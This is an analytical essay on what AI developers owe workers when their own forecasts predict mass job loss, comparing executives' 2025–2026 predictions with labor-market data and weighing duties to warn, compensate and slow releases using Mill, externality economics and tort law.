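# What AI developers owe the public when their own forecasts predict mass job loss

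## What developers have predicted about jobs, and what labor data show

Since 2025, executives at several AI companies have predicted that their products will take over much of today's office work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has given the most specific numbers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, have also made forecasts. Companies seldom announce that a product they are selling may put a large part of the public out of work, and these announcements raise the question of what a company owes the people it expects to lose their jobs.

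Proposals for what AI developers owe the public include publishing their forecasts, sharing data on how customers use AI at work, giving workers advance notice, releasing systems more slowly and paying for the transition. All of these depend on what the companies predicted and how those predictions compare with what has since happened in the labor market.

### Who builds AI, who deploys it and who loses work

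A developer builds and sells frontier AI models. An employer buys access to a model and decides which tasks to give it and what happens to the staff who did those tasks before. Writers on AI policy often call the employer the deployer. Workers bear the results of the employer's decisions. Displacement here means the loss of a job because a machine or program now does its tasks.

The developer therefore makes job cuts possible but orders them only among its own staff. Amodei himself relies on this distinction. He said at a press briefing in May 2026 that "companies have a choice" between doing the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with what they have (Lichtenberg, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Fortune, 2026). In an essay that January, according to Fortune (2026), he had already contrasted "cost savings" with "innovation",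 expected the market to produce both, and urged AI companies to steer their customers toward innovation. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic always does as much as it can to help customers find new revenue with their existing workforce. The essay gives no figures on how many customers do so.

Some companies have two of these roles at once. Microsoft develops models, sells an AI assistant called Copilot and employs many of the office workers whose tasks Suleyman expects AI to do. Anthropic also uses its own AI. By January 2026, AI was doing 90 percent of the programming behind its products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column on a US news site.

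The predicted job losses would also affect people who are never laid off. Amodei and others feared in 2025 that employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only then replace their existing workers. Current workers keep their jobs in the first two steps, but school leavers and graduates have fewer openings. These job seekers have no employer to give them notice or severance pay, and several standard labor statistics miss them.

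### The forecasts from May 2025 to September 2026

The forecast that set off the debate appeared in May 2025, in an interview Amodei gave to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The column reported that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. These figures are the reporters' paraphrase. Amodei's quoted words describe a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", which the column calls one very possible outcome. He also expected that in "as little as a couple of years or less", companies' use of AI would shift from augmentation, where a person works through a task with AI, toward automation, where AI completes the task by itself.

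Later retellings have often dropped the forecast's qualifiers. The original wording was "could", with no probability given. The forecast was about half of entry-level office jobs, but a year later Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, described it as half of white-collar jobs, a far larger group. It is also unclear whether the horizon of one to five years applies to both numbers or only to the unemployment figure. Counted from the interview, that period ends in May 2030.

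On a podcast in June 2025, Altman made a vaguer forecast, with no share of jobs and no date. "A lot of jobs will go away," he said, adding that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he did not expect that to stop. In February 2026 he still expected more displacement, according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei restated his forecast in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, with the same number and time frame but different wording. Axios quoted it as saying that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1 ...". "Will" is firmer than the earlier "could", but "disrupt" is weaker than "wipe out", since a disrupted job can still exist. In the same sentence, he wrote that AI more capable than everyone might arrive in only one to two years. He evidently expects a lag between AI being able to do a job and the job disappearing, which affects how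 much can be inferred about the forecast from a quiet labor market. The essay was, if anything, darker than the interview about the longer run. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, quotes its description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans", which could leave a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

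Suleyman's forecast followed in February 2026, in an interview with the Financial Times. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. He was referring to the work that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer. This is the shortest horizon any of the three men has offered, and it ends between February and August 2027. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, ran the forecast under a headline about all white-collar work and read it as bad news for law and business graduates. However, the quoted forecast is about tasks and includes no figure for job losses or unemployment. An employer can automate most of a job's tasks and keep the person for the rest.

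When Amodei next restated his forecast, at the May 2026 briefing with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he addressed what happens to that person. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this remainder expands to fill the working day, making each person about ten times as productive. He appealed to the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because coal became cheaper to use. Similarly, if AI makes lawyers faster, legal services get cheaper, more people buy them, and demand for lawyers rises. Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the slowest component limits the speed of a whole system. If AI does nine tenths of a job almost instantly, the human tenth becomes the bottleneck, and therefore the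 valuable part.

Amodei qualified the argument almost at once. "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies," he said, and a system under unusual strain may show "weird behaviors" and big disruption. Speed matters, as Lichtenberg pointed out, because the rebalancing takes time. Customers have to discover the cheaper service, firms have to expand, and workers have to retrain. Even a complete rebalancing would not help everyone, since a larger market for legal services can benefit a firm's partners without helping the first-year associates who used to review its documents.

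Three weeks later Altman went further, telling the head of an Australian bank that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and that he "thought there would have been more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs" by then. He still said that the risk had been real and that the harm might yet come. He reasoned partly from a personal experiment in which he delegated his messages and email to AI and then went back to answering them himself. The absence of the losses he had expected is better evidence about other people's jobs than that experiment, which is thin evidence. The official statistics discussed below are directly relevant to whether those losses have occurred.

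By June 2026, Amodei had grown more alarmed again. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes "a decent possibility" that AI will cause "significant enduring job loss" despite every effort to prevent it, and suggests that the loss may be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. In a footnote, he adds that the pace of change may overwhelm the Jevons paradox, the argument he had used a month before. The essay gives no percentage or date for job loss. A policy framework that Anthropic released alongside it says that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if its capabilities continue to advance.

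In September, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled the US economy from 2026 to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces some workers to look for jobs in other occupations. The paper assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported that white-collar employment falls by about 4 percent in the substantial scenario and by more than 20 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent, AI performs almost a third of the economy's work, total output is 32 percent larger, and labor's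 share of national income drops from 60 to 45 percent.

In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent, which falls in the lower part of the range Amodei forecast in May 2025. Even the bottom of his range is therefore close to the most extreme case his own company's economists chose to illustrate with their model, and his upper figure of 20 percent is well above it.

Others in the industry expect no mass job loss. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, thinks AI will not change the number of jobs and will benefit employees who use it, according to Rogelberg's summary of his view. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, argues that automation makes a service cheaper and so raises demand for the people who provide it. Outside the industry, David Solomon of the bank Goldman Sachs points out that US civilian employment has grown by 145 percent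 since 1962, through several waves of automation. This is strong evidence that new work appeared after past disruptions, but weaker evidence about a technology that may be able to do the new work too, which is what Amodei means by a "general labor substitute".

### What the labor data show

Anthropic's own economists have produced one of the more detailed checks on Amodei's forecast. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, published an essay on the social network X that brought together 18 months of the company's research. He found no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) summarizes the essay's evidence. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. There was roughly one job opening for every unemployed person, and employment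 among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. Layoffs remained at pre-pandemic levels, and workers were not changing occupations any faster than before.

Totals like these can hide job losses, because a strong economy may create jobs in one place while AI removes them in another. McCrory therefore also compared occupations, using a method from March 2026. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) ranked occupations by exposure, combining what language models could in theory do with what people were actually using Claude for. If AI were putting people out of work, unemployment should rise faster in the highly exposed occupations than in the others, whatever the economy as a whole was doing. McCrory found no such pattern in newer government data. He also predicted that by the summer of 2027 AI would not have noticeably raised unemployment.

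McCrory's explanation is that AI remains uneven. Every job in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks, includes at least one task that people don't hand to Claude. Complex work still needs someone to direct the model and catch its mistakes, and users with more expertise in their field succeed more often and recover better when Claude makes mistakes. McCrory reasons that if AI were good enough on its own, this expertise would not matter. His argument applies to the models and users of the period he studied, and he concedes that later systems may substitute for people more fully, particularly if AI begins to automate research and innovation.

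A comparison of unemployment rates also misses many of the entry-level workers Amodei singled out. The statistics sort unemployed people by the last job they held, so a graduate who has never worked does not appear under any occupation. A would-be programmer who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. Hiring is the better measure for entry-level work, and McCrory did find that hiring of young workers in highly exposed occupations had softened over the past year.

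The best-known evidence on early-career workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University released in August 2025. They used payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, to track employment by age and occupation from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to July 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. They controlled for firm-wide shocks, so a company's general troubles cannot explain the gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and pay changed much less than employment.

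The 13 percent figure measures how far one group fell behind another, not the share of young workers in these fields who lost a job to AI. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if employers were using AI for beginners' tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory found something similar when they looked at how often people start a new job. Among those aged 22 to 25, the rate of entry into exposed occupations had dropped by about 14 percent. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's guide to the study, notes that this result was only marginally statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for it.

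It is harder to tell whether AI caused the drop. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. McCrory names the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work as influences that are difficult to separate from AI. The Stanford design removes shocks that affect all of a firm's staff alike, but a firm that stops hiring junior programmers to save money would look much the same in its data as one that replaces them with software. *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, reports that hiring also slowed for teenagers' seasonal jobs, which AI hardly touches. A general slump in hiring of young people would explain both the drop and the slowdown in seasonal jobs. It would not by itself explain the gap the Stanford team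 measured between exposed and unexposed occupations, so AI and a general slump may each be part of the explanation.

Studies of the whole workforce have found little sign that AI has changed employment. Rogelberg reports that the Budget Lab at Yale University has found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of several thousand executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90 percent said that AI had had no effect on employment at their workplaces over the previous three years. Both results are consistent with the Stanford study, because workers in their early twenties in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the labor force, and a fall of an eighth in their number would barely change a national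 total. Employers have attributed a growing number of layoffs to AI, but the reason an employer gives is weak evidence of the actual cause.

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to the newest official figures, released on December 4, 2026. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its count for September and October by 78,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labor market. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Hourly pay rose by 3 percent in twelve months, while prices rose by 3.7 percent.

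Economists disagreed about how to read the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that an economy at full employment has few idle people left to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cited high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hold back. The losses by industry do not appear to be caused by AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000, and few jobs in hotels, restaurants and warehouses are desk work. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by current spending on AI equipment.

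The unemployment rate is an incomplete test of any job-loss forecast because it counts as unemployed only people who are looking for work. If someone loses a job to AI and then gives up searching, retires early or returns to college, employment falls but the unemployment rate doesn't rise. In November, 61.8 percent of adults were working or looking for work, and 59.3 percent had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Tracking both shares by age group would reveal displacement that the unemployment rate misses, although an aging population and changes in immigration also affect them.

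### Which parts of the forecasts the data can test

Very few of the developers' predictions have reached their target dates. The table shows what would settle each claim and its status as of early December 2026.

| Forecast | What would settle it | Window closes | Position so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment of 10 to 20% | The official unemployment rate | May 2030 | 4.0% in November 2026 |
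| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | Payroll records by age and occupation | May 2030, if the horizon applies | 13% relative fall at ages 22 to 25 by July 2025, cause in dispute |
| Amodei, January 2026: half of those jobs "disrupted" | Nothing, until someone defines "disrupt" | January 2031 | Untestable as worded |
| Suleyman, February 2026: most professional computer tasks automated | Tests of AI on professional tasks | February to August 2027 | Open |
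| Amodei, June 2026: "decent possibility" of enduring loss | No figure or date given | None | Untestable as worded |
| McCrory, July 2026: no noticeable AI-driven rise in unemployment | Unemployment in exposed and other occupations | July 2027 | Overall rate down from 4.2% to 4.0% |

The data rule out the fastest version of Amodei's forecast, because one year, the short end of his range, passed in May 2026 without any sign of double-digit unemployment. They also count against the idea that mass displacement was already under way in mid-2026. It would have opened a gap between exposed and unexposed occupations, and McCrory looked for one and did not find it. Lichtenberg similarly concludes that the evidence undermines the size and timing of the original crisis scenario but does not refute the milder versions.

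Unemployment could still reach 10 percent by May 2030, the outer end of the range. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November 2026; in a labor force of the same size, a 10 percent rate would mean some 17 million. The rate would have to rise by about one percentage point every seven months. It can rise much faster than that, and in the spring of 2020 it rose by more than ten points in two months. A sudden jump would also be consistent with the forecasts, because the Axios column described the common expectation as a change that comes gradually and then all at once. Stable figures in 2026 fit that account about as well as they fit Huang's.

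Amodei's prediction about entry-level white-collar jobs is hard to test because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no count of them, and he has not said which occupations he includes or what number he is halving. Young workers in exposed occupations are the nearest substitute, and the measured decline among them is about a quarter of the size he predicted, even if AI caused all of it. Employment figures cannot confirm or refute Suleyman's claim, because AI could become able to do most professional tasks by August 2027 while employers were still working out how to respond. For example, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code months before McCrory looked for a rise in unemployment among exposed workers and found none.

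## Why predicting job loss might create a duty, and to whom

Labor data have not yet confirmed the developers' main forecasts, but a duty could exist anyway, because a duty to prepare for harm depends on what a person reasonably expects. An engineer with good reason to think a dam will fail should warn the town below, and the warning is still justified if the dam holds. Amodei has accepted a duty of this kind. *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025) quotes him telling Axios that the producers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

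That is a duty to speak. Whether a developer also owes workers money, or a slower release, depends on a longer argument.

### The argument and the duties it supports

The argument has four premises. The developer foresees serious harm to other people, contributes to it by building and selling the systems, and profits from the sales. It also either knows more about what is coming than the people at risk do or can reduce the harm at modest sacrifice. The conclusion is that the developer owes something to the people it expects to be harmed.

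Foresight and contribution matter most in combination. A weather forecaster who foresees a storm should warn people, but nobody expects the forecaster to repair their roofs, because the forecaster didn't cause the storm. A developer that predicts mass job loss is helping to cause the harm it predicts, so it has more responsibility than a bystander. This does not settle what the developer should do. The other premises each support a different duty.

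Superior knowledge supports a duty to warn. A developer learns what its next model can do before the public does, and it can see what customers use the current one for. A warning takes little effort and helps anyone who would plan differently, such as a student choosing a degree or a legislature deciding whether to expand unemployment insurance. The developer therefore owes the warning to the public, including many people who will never lose a job. But Amodei points out that governments have types of data that Anthropic lacks, so a developer is better placed to disclose capabilities and usage than to predict the national unemployment rate.

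A developer's profit supports a duty to pay a narrower group, the people who lose work or can't find a first job because of AI, on the principle that whoever gains from a change should help those it harms. But employers also gain by saving on wages, and their customers may gain from lower prices. If gaining from displacement creates a debt, the developer and all of these others owe part of it, and a tax is the obvious way to collect from so many people. The developer's fair share depends on how much of the gain it keeps, which may be little if competition drives down the price of AI.

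Developers' control over their models supports a duty to pace. They choose when to release a model, what to charge for it and whether to design it to work alone or alongside a person. Amodei writes that Anthropic keeps looking for ways of working with AI that give people "as active a role as possible". But employers decide on the layoffs. Delay also has much bigger downsides than a warning, because it withholds a useful product from everyone who would have benefited from it. This makes the condition that the developer can reduce the harm "at modest cost" hardest to meet for this duty.

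A developer can consistently accept one of these duties and reject the others. Amodei calls being transparent about AI's risks "my duty as an AI leader". He also suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a basic income if job loss proves large and lasting, but he presents this as good policy and does not say that the companies owe it. His company, Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit, but the argument would apply equally to a company with an ordinary charter.

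### Mill on losing to a competitor

People often lose income to competitors, and the winners usually owe them nothing. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defense of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He observed that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Society permits this because people in general are better off when the prospect of such harm doesn't stop anyone from pursuing their aims. It "admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this kind of suffering, and it should interfere only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force. By this reasoning, a paralegal whose firm switches to an AI model has no more right to be spared the loss than a candidate who is outscored in an exam.

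Mill's rule denies the loser a right to be protected from the loss but doesn't rule out a right to be told about it. In the same chapter, he defends warnings. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Mill also thought the state may require sellers to label poisons, since no buyer could wish not to know. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the buyer of a poison is also the person at risk. Employers buy AI models, but the risk falls on their staff and on job applicants, who most need the warning and would never see it if the developer warned only its customers.

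Mill's exception for fraud would also apply if a developer privately expected mass job loss while assuring workers that their jobs were safe. Workers would turn down chances to retrain because they believed the developer, and Mill's principle would give them no reason to accept the result.

Mill's tolerance of competition also rests on a factual claim, that it serves the general interest. In an earlier book, *The Principles of Political Economy*, he examined this claim for machinery, using the example of a farmer with 2,000 quarters of grain (an old measure of volume). The grain feeds his workers for a year, and they produce 2,400 quarters, leaving him a profit of 400, or 20 percent. He then spends half his capital on a permanent improvement to the land, which leaves 1,000 quarters in later years, enough to feed half as many workers. If the improved land yields only 1,500 quarters, he can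 replace the 1,000 and keep 500, a profit of 25 percent on his original capital. The farmer is better off, although total output has fallen by 900 quarters and half the workers have lost their jobs. Profit alone is therefore poor evidence that an innovation benefits everyone.

Mill thought that such cases were rare. He argued that improvements arrive gradually and that investors pay for them out of new savings rather than money that would have gone on wages. But he conceded that improvements would harm workers as a class if they "took place suddenly to a great amount", and he wanted legislators to slow the pace if that happened. Economists have since abandoned his idea that wages come out of a limited stock of capital, but his concern about speed doesn't depend on it. Amodei's forecasts describe much faster change than Mill had in mind, so a developer that believes them can't rely on Mill's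 optimism.

Even gradual improvements almost always put some group out of work. Mill described these workers as "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity" and held that nothing deserved a legislator's care more. But he assigned the duty to governments and did not mention inventors or manufacturers.

### Losses passed on through prices

Economists have a more technical version of the point about competition, based on a traditional distinction between two kinds of side effect (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986, *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*). A technological externality affects other people directly, as when a factory pollutes a river. A pecuniary externality affects them only by changing prices, including their wages. Pollution makes a market inefficient, but a change in prices does not if the market is ideal.

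Suppose AI lowers the price of translating a document from $100 to $60. A translator who still does the job earns $40 less and the client pays $40 less, so the loss and the gain cancel out. People who couldn't afford a translation before can now buy one. In an ideal market, a translator who leaves the trade immediately finds other work at a wage that reflects what she can do. A tax that kept the old price would cost clients at least as much as it saved translators. On this view, job losses are how an economy moves labor to where it is more useful, and they need no correction.

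Gains and losses cancel only in total. One person's ruin and a thousand people's small savings can add up to zero, but whether the ruined person deserves help is a separate question of fairness. The cancellation also requires markets for every risk and well-informed buyers and sellers. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that when either is missing, price changes affect total welfare, and some set of taxes and subsidies could in principle make everyone better off. They thought this was true of "for practical purposes, all economies".

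The most relevant missing market for displaced workers is insurance. Before anyone knows which occupations AI will affect, many workers would gladly pay a premium for a policy that pays out if theirs is one of them, but they can't buy one. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) noted in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* that insurers don't cover people's earning ability, and that social programs such as unemployment insurance only partly fill the gap. A good forecast may make private insurance even harder to obtain, because insurers won't cover an occupation once everybody expects AI to take it over. Any public scheme would work best if a government set it up while the losers were still unknown.

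Missing insurance doesn't by itself mean that firms automate too much. In one of Lee and Zeckhauser's two numerical examples, everyone would gain if producers took more risk, and in the other, if they took less. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to expect too much automation. In their model, displaced workers go through unemployment or retraining and expect their pay to recover later, but they can't borrow enough against that future pay to get by until then. Firms weigh present costs against future gains as their shareholders would, and the shareholders aren't short of cash, so firms ignore that workers' losses come when they can least afford them. Slowing automation raises welfare by about 4 percent in the model, even if the government places no value on equality. If workers could insure themselves before their occupations were automated, the market outcome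 would be efficient.

These models are a good answer to the claim that the market has already taken care of displaced workers, but they are a weaker basis for a duty on any particular company. This is because the remedies in them are taxes, transfers and insurance, which a government can apply to every firm but a single developer can't.

### Whether rivals, employers or governments should bear the duty

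If Anthropic stopped selling Claude, its customers could buy a similar model from OpenAI or Google, and many of the same jobs would still be lost. Morris quotes Amodei making this point in 2025: "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it." Amodei thought the train could still be steered, by ten degrees or so. The objection challenges the premise that the developer contributes to the harm, since it is unclear what the developer adds if the harm would happen anyway.

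*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies that foresee a bad outcome may still be unable to avoid it. It models employers that sell to the same consumers, including each other's workers. Suppose ten identical firms can each do a task for $100 in wages or $70 with AI, so automating it saves $30. The displaced worker replaces 30 percent of the lost pay from other sources and would have spent half of the rest on the ten firms' products, so their combined sales fall by $35. The firm that automated the task bears only a tenth of that loss, $3.50, and comes out $26.50 ahead. But if all ten firms automate one task each, every firm saves $30 and loses $35 in sales.

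Each firm profits by automating no matter what the others do, so each has a reason to break any promise to hold back, even if all of them foresee the result. In the paper's illustrative example, where AI costs 30 percent of the wage, firms in a crowded market automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task can remove the excess, but a universal basic income can't because it doesn't change each firm's incentive to automate. The basic model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Relaxing these assumptions changes when the problem arises and how large it is, but doesn't eliminate it.

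Developers face a problem similar to that of the firms in this model if each would lose customers by holding back and none could change the outcome alone. The objection about rivals therefore weighs heavily against a duty to delay a release unilaterally. It has no force against a duty to warn, since a warning is just as useful when a competitor stays silent. It has little force against a duty to pay, because the developer has made the sales and has the money. It also can't be a complete excuse, because every developer could then point to the others, and no one would be responsible for a loss they caused together.

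A single company can address the pace of AI development by supporting rules that also bind its rivals. Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to provide "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on model testing and job displacement. A company that believes it can't safely slow down alone has a particularly strong reason not to lobby against measures that would slow everyone.

Employers are closer to the harm than developers are. They decide who leaves, they know their staff, and writers on the ethics of plant closings have long debated what employers owe their workers. But an employer usually learns what a new model can do only when its competitors do, and it has no relationship with the graduates it never hires. Governments can tax everyone who gains from AI, pay relief to people with no employer, and set a pace for the whole industry. These are good reasons to give governments most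 of the responsibility for income support. But they need early information to act in time, and only developers have much of that information. A government's programs also mostly serve its own residents, while developers sell their models abroad.

Several parties can therefore share the duties. An employer owes its staff notice and fair treatment, the government owes income support and common rules, and the developer owes disclosure and a share of the cost. If a legislature fails to act, the case for voluntary relief from developers is stronger, though no company could replace a national system of unemployment insurance.

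### Why tort law rarely compensates lost income

A worker who lost a job to AI and sued the developer for negligence would very probably lose under current US tort law. The worker's loss would be pure economic loss, which *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) defines as a loss of money without personal injury or property damage. The general duty to avoid carelessly injuring others doesn't extend to this kind of loss, so the worker would have to show some specific ground for a duty.

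A gas leak near Los Angeles shows how strictly courts apply this rule. In October 2015 a storage facility began to leak, and about 15,000 people had to move away before the company stopped the leak four months later. Local businesses lost their customers and sued for the lost income. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that they could not recover it. The losses were real and foreseeable, but the court saw no principled way to limit such claims. The businesses proposed a limit of five miles from the leak, which would have covered a shop 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, and suppliers and laid-off employees could have sued next. Courts in California, Connecticut and the District of Columbia had already rejected claims for lost wages by people whose workplaces closed after an explosion or a flood.

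A displaced worker's claim would be weaker than any of these. The gas company's alleged carelessness caused an accident, whereas an AI model that replaces a worker may be doing what the developer designed it to do and the employer paid for.

The recognized exceptions don't help much. California allows recovery when a transaction was meant to benefit the plaintiff, as when a notary's mistake costs someone an inheritance. Developers don't sell models to employers for the benefit of the people the models replace. Courts also hold defendants liable for careless statements they made so that someone could rely on them. A student who gave up on law school because of Amodei's forecast would struggle to use that rule, because Amodei was addressing the general public. A 1985 New Jersey decision is more promising. It let an airline sue a railroad over a fire that closed the airline's terminal for twelve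 hours, because the airline belonged to an identifiable group that the railroad had reason to know would lose money. A forecast that named an occupation and estimated its losses might meet that test. But as Cuéllar noted, courts elsewhere have almost unanimously declined to follow New Jersey.

A developer may have a moral duty to displaced workers even if they have no legal claim against it. Farnsworth calls the idea that losing money is naturally less serious than being hurt "mostly nonsense", and attributes the limits on liability for financial losses to practical reasons. People in a transaction can often allocate financial risks by contract, and victims of other people's accidents can often insure themselves, as a restaurant can against an interruption to its business. Most displaced workers can do neither, because they have no contract with the developer and can't insure their earning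 ability.

The fear of unlimited liability applies fully to AI. If a developer owed compensation for every job its models helped eliminate, nobody could estimate the total in advance, and the developer might withdraw products that do far more good than harm. This is a reason to prefer a contribution that a legislature sets over one that courts work out case by case.

### The candor problem

Basing liability on a warning discourages companies from giving one, a problem for forecasts that also has a close parallel in the gas leak case. The businesses wanted liability to extend as far as the evacuation zone. Cuéllar objected that a company that cared only about money would then have a reason to keep evacuation zones small, which could be dangerous.

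A duty that begins when a developer publishes a job-loss forecast would also encourage developers to be vague. If two developers had equally capable models and the same internal estimate of the damage, only the one that published its estimate would have to contribute to a fund for displaced workers. Anthropic would owe a great deal because Amodei gave numbers, and OpenAI would owe much less because Altman's June 2025 forecast had none. Executives could reduce what their companies owe by being vague, without having to lie.

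If the duty depended on a developer's internal forecasts, the developer couldn't avoid it by keeping them secret. But it could avoid the duty by not making forecasts, and the public would lose the knowledge that makes a warning possible. The duty could instead depend on what a competent developer should have foreseen, whether or not it made a forecast. This would remove the incentive not to forecast, but a court or regulator would have to decide what a developer should have known about a question on which economists still disagree.

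Whether a developer has a duty should not depend on whether it published its forecast. If foresight creates the duty, the developer had it before saying anything, and publishing fulfills the part that requires warning people. The other parts could depend on facts that the developer can't change by keeping quiet.

One such fact is how capable its models are. A duty could begin when a model passes tests of professional work at a set level, which would often be early enough for workers to prepare. But McCrory found no significant effect on the labor market, which suggests that capability is a poor guide to how many jobs will be lost. Someone other than the developer would also need to run the tests. Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power, but only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, not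 for job loss.

Revenue is easier to verify because auditors already check it, and it roughly shows how much a developer has gained and can afford to pay. But it doesn't distinguish between a product that replaces accountants and one that saves nurses time. It also misses developers that give their models away, even though a free model can displace as many people as a paid one.

Observed displacement is the closest measure of the harm itself. Amodei thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if job loss turns out to be large and permanently lowers the demand for labor. But observed displacement comes too late to trigger a warning, and using it as a trigger requires economists to agree on how many job losses AI has caused. They do not yet agree even about young workers in exposed occupations. Even if they did, employment statistics would not show whose model was responsible.

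Each trigger therefore suits a different duty. Capability could determine when a developer must start disclosing what it knows, observed displacement could determine how much relief workers receive, and revenue could determine how much of that relief each developer pays for. Under this arrangement, a company would gain nothing by playing down its forecast.

### How the duty changes with the probability of harm

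An uncertain forecast can still create duties, but the amount of uncertainty affects which ones. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can do much of the work in an occupation of 100,000 people. Suppose also that relief would cost $10,000 per displaced worker, and that delaying the release by six months would give people time to prepare, which would reduce each displaced worker's loss from $40,000 to $20,000. The table gives three possible outcomes with invented probabilities.

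| Outcome | Probability | Workers displaced | Cost of relief | Losses avoided by a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 2,000 | $20 million | $40 million |
| Serious | 30% | 10,000 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Severe | 10% | 50,000 | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 9,200 | $92 million | $184 million |

The severe outcome is unlikely, but it accounts for more than half of the expected job losses. A developer that planned only for the most likely outcome would prepare for 2,000 displaced workers instead of 9,200.

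A warning is easy to justify here. If it costs $1 million to prepare and saves each displaced worker $1,000 by prompting people to look for other work sooner, the expected benefit is $9.2 million. Even if only the severe outcome would displace workers, a 2 percent chance of it would be enough to cover the cost. Warnings can also do harm, for example by scaring students away from an occupation that turns out to be safe. That is a reason to publish the probabilities together with the job-loss figures.

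The right amount of relief is harder to set in advance. If the developer set aside the average of $92 million and paid it out however many workers lost their jobs, it would spend more than four times what workers need in the mild case and less than a fifth of what they need in the severe one. A promise to pay $10,000 for each worker actually displaced has the same expected cost and matches the need in every case. The promise is credible only if the developer can pay $500 million in the severe case, so it would need reserves, insurance or a public guarantee.

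Suppose a six-month delay would cost customers $250 million in lost savings. That is more than the $184 million in losses the delay would be expected to avoid, so on these figures the developer has no duty to wait. If the probability of the severe outcome rose to 20 percent and that of the mild one fell to 50 percent, the expected benefit of the delay would be $280 million, and the developer would have a duty to wait. A smaller expected benefit might be enough if a dollar matters more to someone who has just lost a job than to a customer. If early signs could show which outcome was coming, the developer could release the model in steps and slow down only if the signs were bad.

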